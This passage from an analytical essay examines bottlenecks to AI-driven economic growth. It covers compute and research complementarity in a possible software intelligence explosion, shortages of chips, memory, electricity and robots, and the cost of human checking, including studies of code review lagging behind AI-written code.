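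This part of his case rests largely on judgement, and the equal weights may overstate the ceilings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceilings are much lower.

| θ | σ | Ceiling if compute is half of spending | Ceiling if compute is two thirds |
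|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

At the lower end of Davidson's range, the ceiling falls from 32 to less than 8, which is below the minimum he finds plausible. Anyone who shares his intuition about what excellent researchers could do would have to conclude that θ is closer to zero than he suggested.

His strongest argument comes from the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If progress had depended strictly on those experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is good evidence against a literal σ = 0 but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because laboratories were also hiring quickly and buying more compute.

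Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any experiment at a fixed level of capability. If those experiments are informative enough, the number of useful experiments grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the condition for explosive growth becomes φ + λ > 1 regardless of σ. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software-only explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware.

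### Small experiments and large models

Both sides agree that good researchers can save some compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute AI systems save on eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. In each attempt, either an AI model or a human expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried them out. Every attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt.

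The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach a comparable result (95 percent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this saving has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the two-input model, the ceilings in the table also limit how much compute extra intelligence can save without reducing output. A saving of 2.3 already exceeds the ceiling of 2 for θ = −1 with equal weights, but the confidence interval is too wide to rule out that ceiling.

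Models have quickly become better at reaching an expert's result early, but the quality of their final results after the full 40 hours has grown much more slowly. Relative to the experts' results, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without speeding up. Frontier research has to go beyond existing results, so the slower trend may be more relevant. Jaffe and Sherburn also show that if the faster trend continued and applied to frontier research, one forecasting model's probability of an explosion driven by better experimental judgement alone would rise from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive, and experiments on one chip cannot show whether it is justified.

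Results from small experiments do not always hold for large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who argue that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to a gain of less than 8-fold for small models and about 98-fold for large ones. A laboratory that tested only small models would have missed much of the benefit. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that further research could improve those methods. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

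In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments if those at a thousandth of the largest scale are informative. But this is a one-time gain, and a fixed ratio between the size of useful experiments and the largest runs leaves the condition for explosive growth unchanged. Explosive growth would require useful experiments to keep shrinking relative to the largest runs as AI improves. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, they would have to become about 1.6 times smaller with each doubling of algorithmic quality. Nobody has measured whether AI can shrink them that quickly.

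Better extrapolation would also save time. A full training run can take three months or more, and developers cannot study the finished model until the run ends. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories could avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model.

### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ and ask how strong the whole feedback loop is today. Their loop has three steps: more research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three responses exceeds 1:

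$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A}\;>\;1$$

The first term is the return to research, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second, ε with subscripts R and C, is how much research effort responds to AI capability, and the third is how much capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. A shortage of compute for experiments would lower the second term, because more capable AI would then add less to research.

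The first term is taken to be 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. At that rate, gaining one point through better algorithms alone requires about a 15 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if each additional point also raises research productivity by at least that much.

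The estimated actual increase in productivity is about 9 percent per point. Anthropic staff reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The estimate is the compound rate that produces a fourfold gain over 16 points.

That number is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect that staff overestimated their gains. The reports also concern a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and cover human tasks, which are only part of research. If labour made up a third of research effort and σ were 1, fourfold labour productivity would raise the total by 59 percent, or about 3 percent per point.

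But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those points would have met the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. At that rate, and with research effort still tripling, the threshold would be about 7 percent, and an increase of 9 percent would exceed it. The calculation supports their conclusion that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but it does not show how close the loop is to becoming so.

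They also suggest calculating the second term from spending, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a number that expresses how much a gain in capability is worth compared with more copies. Existing estimates of that number range from 0.15 to 0.3. At the higher value, running AI researchers would have to take at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at the lower value even all of it would barely be enough. This method assumes that laboratories divide their research budgets in the most cost-effective way, and the estimates behind it date from 2023.

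No laboratory has published the share of its research compute that AI uses for internal coding. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at no more than 1 percent, but it could now be anywhere below 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also lack reliable figures for algorithmic progress since 2024 and for the shares of spending that go to researchers and experiments.

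Meeting the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. If AI could improve just one of two processes that each use half of the compute, total efficiency could at most double, because the other process would still need as much compute as before. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without gaining similar ability in areas where results are harder to check.

The most informative evidence would come from experiments in which laboratories gave research teams different amounts of labour and compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider such experiments the best way forward because the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. The experiments would be expensive, though Cunningham and colleagues suggest that varying AI labour would cost less than varying human labour, and that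 surveying research managers would cost even less.

The supply of compute is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about 3.3 times a year in the world's AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget. That is much faster than the growth of ordinary machinery, so the premise that the other inputs grow slowly does not fit compute well. But the compute used in leading training runs has grown even faster, by 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If that continued, full-size experiments would become scarcer even as laboratories bought more chips. Laboratories can keep buying more only as long as manufacturers can make enough chips and power companies can supply enough electricity.

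## Chips, electricity, machines and materials

Chips, power stations and robots, unlike land and elapsed time, are reproducible inputs, which means that companies can make more of them by investing. A shortage of a reproducible input rarely holds back an economy for ever if people will pay for more, but it can do so for many years, because factories take a long time to build and few companies know how to build them.

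Long construction times cause the worst shortages when demand grows quickly. Suppose demand for a chip grows by 40 percent a year, but its makers expect 20 percent and build only enough capacity for that. If a new factory takes one year to build, supply covers 86 percent of demand when it opens. If it takes four years, supply covers only 54 percent, because the forecasting error compounds each year.

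This is a shortage of capacity, which investment eventually ends. A shortage of the underlying resource is harder to end because each additional unit costs more to obtain. Silicon is one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so chip shortages come from a lack of factories. A water shortage in a drought-prone region is closer to a resource shortage. Most of the shortages that held back AI hardware in 2026 were of capacity.

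### What the technology companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in January | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
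| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | more than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July one because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had expected to use. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft was therefore short of finished computing capacity, not money. Companies can get a place in their suppliers' queues by signing contracts for future purchases. Google has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, more than four times its planned spending for 2026.

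Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). If investors lose confidence in the returns, financing could become the main constraint before the factories catch up with demand.

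### Chip factories and packaging

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes advanced chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April that a new fabrication plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts" (Nenni 2026, *TSMC to Elon Musk*).

Many plants are already planned or under construction. In October Wei counted nearly 25 construction projects worldwide, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on TSMC's quarterly call. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027 and added another plant in Taiwan that should start production in the first half of 2028.

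TSMC processed 3.3 million wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, in the first quarter of 2025 and about 4.3 million a year later, according to All About Industries (2026). Its output grew 30 percent, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better chips explain part of the difference. Another part comes from giving AI a larger share of the wafers, which cannot continue indefinitely. AI processors brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If their share of wafers was 18 percent, that share could grow at most five- or sixfold before nothing remained for phones and other computers. The actual share was probably lower, because AI chips are expensive, so it may be able to grow more than that.

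A finished wafer needs further work before it becomes a working AI processor. In a process called CoWoS, TSMC mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that Wei called capacity for this step "extremely tight" in July. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found it still in short supply in September, along with TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October the company promised to ensure sufficient CoWoS capacity for its customers.

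The shadow price of an advanced wafer is higher than the price TSMC charges. Wei has said that he wants to avoid sudden price increases like those in the memory market, so some customers who would pay more have to wait.

### Memory

An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. The usual type, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have moved production toward HBM, leaving less capacity for the ordinary DRAM that phones and computers use as working memory.

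In March Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, said the supply of memory wafers was more than 20 percent below demand and adding more would take at least four to five years. *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that combined prices of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130 percent by the end of 2026. In October SK Hynix said it expected demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (TechRadar, 2026).

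SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage, so its forecast that the memory shortage may last until 2030 needs independent support. The bank UBS expects DRAM to stay short until at least the second quarter of 2028, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* (2026). Buyers' behaviour is better evidence than either forecast. They have signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). These contracts support the forecast of a shortage through 2028, but they do not establish that it will last until 2030.

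In the AI supply chain, memory is currently the clearest case of income moving to the owners of a scarce input. The memory maker SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.1 billion on revenue of $78.1 billion in the third quarter, a margin of about 80%, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

Profits like these should attract investment, but they also give existing producers a reason to be careful about adding capacity. If a 20 percent shortfall raises prices by 130 percent, buyers cut their purchases by only about a quarter of a percent for each 1 percent rise in price. This estimate is rough because the shortfall and price figures cover somewhat different products. At that elasticity, 10 percent more memory would lower prices by about 30 percent, and the makers as a group would earn less. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in 2026, which is less than half of one quarter's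 operating profit.

They also fear that demand will fall before the new factories open. In late October, SK Hynix shares were almost 50 percent below their mid-year peak, partly because investors worried about delays to data centres. Wei has similar worries about chips. *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference* (Nenni, 2026) reports that he said in January he was "very nervous" about investing more than $50 billion in a year, and had spent three or four months checking whether customers' demand was real. TSMC has since raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

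The South Korean government wants to double the country's memory capacity within five years. This requires growth of about 15 percent a year, which is fast for heavy industry but slow compared with the growth of AI computing. New plants from Samsung in South Korea and Micron in Japan should open in 2028, but published dates can be unreliable. Tom's Hardware reports that a $13 billion SK Hynix plant will be completed at the end of 2027, while Root.cz reports that a plant of the same cost will start operating only in 2030, though they may be describing different plants.

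### Buildings, turbines and transformers

The chips then need a building with power and cooling. The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI will use to train new models, should cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Mytton's *AI's power problem* notes that sites of this size reach full power over several years.

A large building project depends on many deliveries, and one late part can delay the whole project. If a site needs ten items and each has a 90 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent. The Information describes several such setbacks at American data centres. In one case builders had to get a Chinese transformer rebuilt, and in another a gas pipeline had no capacity left. Quartz (2026) reports that slow permits and a shortage of skilled builders are holding back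 TSMC's expansion in the United States.

GE Vernova, one of the main suppliers of turbines for gas power plants, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B* (2026) reports that the company expects to have at least 130 GW under contract by the end of the year. GE Vernova is also buying the Trench Group, which makes high-voltage parts for electricity grids. The purchase gives it more control over those parts but does not in itself increase their supply.

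Transformers raise or lower the voltage of electricity on its way to the chips. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman says delivery dates now run as late as 2029, which is delaying many data centres, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

The next table shows when a company that decided on new equipment in November 2026 could expect to use it, if these estimates are right.

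| New equipment | Expected wait | Available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory at full output | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 | Nenni |
| Additional memory wafers | At least 4 to 5 years | 2030 to 2031 or later | Tom's Hardware |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | 2031 | Martucci |
| Transformer | Up to 3 years | By 2029 | TechSoda |

Grid connections have no comparable figure because the wait depends heavily on the site. The dates for chips, memory and turbines are similar, so it is hard to say which will be the main constraint around 2030. Over the next two years, much depends on what each company ordered before 2026.

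### The dispute over electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, and could use 950 TWh by 2030. These figures come from *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), a commentary that draws on the International Energy Agency. The 2025 total was less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. The increase to 2030 would equal about 53 GW running continuously, less than half the capacity of the turbines GE Vernova had on its books in July, though those turbines are for all kinds of customers.

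CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* nevertheless starts from the premise that electricity is the most severe limit on American computing power. Mytton agrees that reliable power is harder to obtain on time than AI chips. Grid operators must keep supplying existing customers, so they change their networks cautiously, while developers want to connect new sites as soon as possible.

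American utilities also have little recent experience of growth. Fortune (2026) reports that the grid watchdog NERC expects summer peak demand in North America to rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, 69 percent more than it forecast a year earlier. After about 25 years of little growth, the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", according to one expert, Gramlich. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reports that some regions are so short of grid capacity that construction of new data centres has stopped.

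The shortage of electricity for data centres is mostly a problem of delivery. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to them. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin also blames local bottlenecks more than a worldwide lack of electricity. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that could switch to batteries or its own generators during those hours of peak demand would need much less new capacity from the grid.

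The argument against electricity as the true limit is that AI companies can afford to pay a lot for it. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives an older estimate of $20 billion for the chips in a 1 GW data centre and $10 billion for the building. If the chips last six years, as Google assumes for its servers, they lose $3.3 billion in value each year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $440 million.

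If the company generated its own power at three times that price, it would pay about $880 million more a year, roughly a quarter of what it would lose by leaving the chips idle for a year while it waited for grid power. Memory has become much more expensive since Asterisk made its estimate, so leaving hardware idle now costs even more. A company that already owns the chips would therefore pay almost any realistic electricity price to run them.

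A rich company can outbid others for a turbine, but if every buyer bids more, the price rises and the number of turbines barely changes until manufacturers expand. GE Vernova's profit margin has improved partly because of higher prices and selective acceptance of orders, according to dpa-AFX. Companies can also use small gas engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. These alternatives make a fixed ceiling on electricity unlikely, but the supply of each also depends on factory capacity and delivery times.

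Some of the largest buyers say that electricity is not their main problem. When Wei asked a cloud company in January whether it had enough power, it replied that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that the bottleneck was chips from TSMC. The company had an obvious reason to say this to its supplier. Its account is still compatible with Mytton's, because a company that secured power years ago may be short of chips even if newcomers that have chips are waiting for a grid connection.

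The growth figures suggest that electricity is slowing the expansion but not stopping it. Consumption has to rise by about 14 percent a year to reach 950 TWh by 2030, and it rose by 17 percent in 2025. According to Candelon and colleagues, the IEA finds that shortages of grid connections and equipment already limit its faster scenarios. Hoffman's claim that only about 5 of 16 announced gigawatts are under construction is weaker evidence, because companies can announce projects long before they are ready to build.

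Demand could also turn out much lower than expected. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry predicted that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. He estimates that AI's energy efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year and warns that investors could waste more than $100 billion on unnecessary construction. Companies have continued to spend heavily since he wrote in May 2025, but the 1999 prediction helps explain why turbine makers and utilities hesitate to build for the highest forecasts.

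### Robots

AI needs machines to do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. The world has around 3.6 billion workers. At the 2024 rate, manufacturers would take more than 60 years to supply one new robot for every hundred workers, even if none wore out.

Industrial robots cost about $20,000 on average, which is 63 cents an hour for a robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year and lasts eight years, so the price of the hardware does not explain why there are so few of them. Buyers also have to pay for grippers, sensors, safety barriers and maintenance, and for engineers to program the robot and adapt the workplace to it. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a fixed position because it is hard to make them do anything else reliably.

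In many workplaces, intelligence may be the input that limits output today. Better AI could let the same robot arm handle mixed parts or recover from a mistake, and a company could install the new software on every compatible robot within days. If this doubled the output of all 4.7 million robots, further growth would require even better software or more robots, and by then companies would want many more robots than manufacturers could supply.

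Reliability limits how much of this gain is usable. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time completes a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task about 95 percent of the time, which may still be too low if someone has to help after each failure. A video of one successful attempt is weak evidence about these rates. Some failures come from poor decisions, which AI can correct, but others come from worn gears, slipping grippers or weak batteries.

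Humanoid robots would put more pressure on parts suppliers. An industrial arm usually has six powered joints or fewer. A humanoid with 30 such joints needs 30 motors and often as many precision gearboxes. A million of them would need 30 million motors, about nine times as many as went into all the industrial robots built in 2024. Each humanoid might also need 200 gigabytes of memory or more, according to a Micron estimate reported by TechRadar. That is as much as a dozen ordinary laptops have, and robot makers would have to compete with data centres for it. Micron sells memory, so its estimate may be too high.

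AI can design a better gearbox or a more efficient production line, and may shorten the time engineers spend on both. Someone still has to build the line, obtain machine tools accurate enough to cut the gears, and find out which parts fail after thousands of hours of use. How much growth might follow if robots did this work is a separate question.

Humanoid robots could be produced on a large scale. The car industry makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, and a typical car weighs about 20 times as much as a humanoid robot, so millions of robots would need little additional steel or aluminium. But car factories don't make the parts robots need, and their owners will convert the factories only if they expect lasting demand.

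### Minerals and water

Some materials are important even though they are used in small quantities. China refines about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in power electronics and some kinds of chips, according to Candelon and colleagues. Gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium refining, and other countries could recover more of it. The shortage is therefore in refining capacity, and dependence on a single country makes it worse. The same applies to rare-earth magnets, which are used in many robot motors and also come mostly from China.

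New refineries take years to build and may lose money if Chinese producers lower their prices. New mines take longer, often more than a decade from discovery to production. AI might help geologists choose where to drill or chemists find a substitute for a scarce metal. A substitute can relieve a shortage faster than a new mine if manufacturers do not have to redesign and retest the whole product.

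Water supply is harder to increase. Candelon and colleagues cite a projection that data centres in Texas could use as much as 399 billion gallons a year by 2030, up from 49 billion in 2025. Operators can use less water by recirculating it or cooling with air, but air cooling generally takes more electricity, so operators short of both have to choose which to save.

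## Human judgement, checking and responsibility

A company with enough chips and electricity can run thousands of AI workers, but people may still have to choose the tasks, check the work and take responsibility for the results. People can be needed for four reasons, and each could be removed in a different way.

| Why a person stays | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot yet do the step reliably | Deciding when a research idea has failed | Better AI |
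| Checking the AI's work is costly | Reading a large change to a bank's software | Cheaper checks, or mistakes that do less damage |
| Someone must be answerable | Signing off a medical scan | New liability rules or insurance |
| Customers want a human | A live concert | A change in tastes, or products people like more |

Better AI directly removes only the first reason. It can help with the others, since AI can write software tests, and a long record of accurate results may persuade an insurer. But if the law requires a doctor's signature, a hospital still needs a doctor, however accurate its software is.

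### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) describes production in which one failed step can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Output equals the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, so five steps with a quality of 0.8 each give an output of about 0.33. If the quality of one step falls to zero, so does output.

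Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend the model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed hours on the others and do them better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the calculation. If machines do k of the n tasks at quality q, and the worker has h hours and adds a units of quality per hour, output is

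$$Y = q^{k}\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Suppose the worker has 40 hours for five tasks, and each hour adds 0.1 to a task's quality. Spending eight hours on each task gives the quality of 0.8 above. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend ten hours on each of the other four and raise their quality to 1.

| Quality of the machine's work | Output if the worker still spends 8 hours per task | Output if the worker spends 10 hours per task |
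|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The machine can therefore be much worse than the worker and still raise output. It breaks even at a quality of 0.33, which is 41 percent of the worker's quality on that task. But the break-even point depends on how useful the extra time is. If two more hours raised the quality of each remaining task only to 0.85, the machine would need a quality of at least 0.63.

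Automating one task also changes the value of automating the next, so a firm may do best to automate several tasks at once or none. Suppose a job has three tasks, and quality has no upper limit. The worker achieves a quality of 1 on each task, and a machine can do any of them at 1.5. Output is 1 without machines, about 3.4 with one machine and 6.75 with two. If each machine costs 2.8 units of output, the firm keeps about 0.6 with one machine, which is less than it had with none, and 1.15 with two.

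Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the tasks AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks are complements. Their model fits Charles Jones's contrast between radiologists and Uber drivers, in which pay can rise if machines take over only part of a job. The newsletter essay adds that a firm gains most from automating the last task, because it can then stop paying the worker. One reader concluded that workers in jobs with many tasks could become steadily more valuable until machines take over the last few tasks very quickly.

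### The cost of checking

In the O-ring model, the firm knows how good the machine's work is. In practice, someone often has to check. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and AI can draft it for almost nothing. Checking the draft takes the person 15 minutes and catches every mistake. If the draft is wrong, the person redoes the whole task.

| Share of AI drafts that are right | Person's average time per task | Speed-up |
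|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 minutes | 1.3 |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 2.2 |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 3.8 |
| 100% | 15 minutes | 4.0 |

Beyond a certain point, greater accuracy saves little time. Raising accuracy from 99 to 100 percent saves 36 seconds per task, while halving the checking time saves seven and a half minutes.

The person could also stop checking. At 80 percent accuracy, this makes sense only if a missed mistake does less harm than losing about two and a quarter hours of work. At 99 percent, that limit rises to about 26 hours. Greater accuracy therefore removes the need for many routine checks, but not where one mistake could shut down a payment system. The firm also has to know how accurate the AI is, which it can learn only by checking many drafts.

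Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, counts checking as part of a "packaging cost", which also covers specifying a task, supplying the data and making the result safe to pay for. In his model, firms create new tasks for AI only if this cost is lower than the value of a solution multiplied by the AI's chance of finding it. If a solution is worth $100 and packaging costs $90, a firm will use AI that succeeds 95 percent of the time but not AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time. If packaging costs $110, the firm will not use even AI that always succeeds.

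The effort needed to check work varies greatly. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof by itself, while an expert may need days to judge a research paper.

Firms can also save time by checking less often. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study chains of consecutive steps that AI completes before a person checks the final result. Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job, and a person needs 10 minutes to check each and 15 minutes to do the step between them. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, human time could fall from 35 minutes to 10. This may be worthwhile even if the person is better at the middle step, as long as mistakes are still easy to find at the end. The study reports evidence that AI tends to take over neighbouring steps, and that AI is used less in jobs where the steps it suits are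 scattered.

### Code review at one company

Software provides the best evidence so far on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

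In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff could use AI coding tools without a spending limit. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

AI may account for only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after the developer adopted AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI increased output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The extra work does not appear to be padding, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines,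 and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance.

Human review did not keep up.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month. If the company had required written comments on the same share of pull requests as before, its reviewers' actual output would have been enough for only a 1.7-fold increase in pull requests. Instead it turned to automated review, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

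The available measures show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share of changes they later reversed stayed flat. But reversals mostly capture mistakes that someone notices quickly, and miss many defects and outages, as well as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The increase in bug fixes could reflect old faults or new ones that AI introduced. Human review was thus a bottleneck that the company could largely remove by changing its own practice, but nobody has yet measured what harm this did.

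He et al. consider the company close to a best case. AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones.

The decline in review varies across open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. For contributors who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50 percent before such agents were in use, and it then fell below 30 percent. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit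 review. The decline therefore seems to depend on how each project is run as well as on how much AI it uses.

### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines later stages of production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It compares the change in output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents work under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents finish a task alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

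| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

Adding the effects together, Demirer and colleagues report about 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases. This slightly exaggerates the gap because autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves, so the study counts their effect on releases as zero. Excluding the agents, commits rise by about 145 percent and releases still rise by 30 percent.

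Busy periods that begin around the time developers adopt AI probably explain little of the result. Developers who adopted a paid GitHub plan without AI features also became more active, but only briefly. Adopting Docker, a coding tool without AI, had a lasting effect on commits of only about 23 percent.

The study attributes the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. With that elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, even infinite code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent. This calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed. If developers had little reason to release more software, the data would look much the same, and the estimate would reflect a lack of demand rather than a shortage of human effort.

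Most of the gain disappears before colleagues see the code, so their review cannot explain most of the gap. With interactive agents, lines of code increase by 741 percent, but pull requests increase by only 65 percent. Part of this difference is probably due to wordier code, and part to the time developers spend checking and combining what the agents write.

Review could explain some of the later drop from 65 to 20 percent, but so could product decisions. A team that releases monthly may put more into each version instead of releasing more often. On these figures, each release would contain nearly 40 percent more pull requests than before, so the number of releases understates how much new software reaches users.

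Weak demand may plausibly explain why releasing more applications has not increased their total use. The number of new applications has risen in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on the download site SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional applications are poor or users have not found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so a good new one may mainly take users from another.

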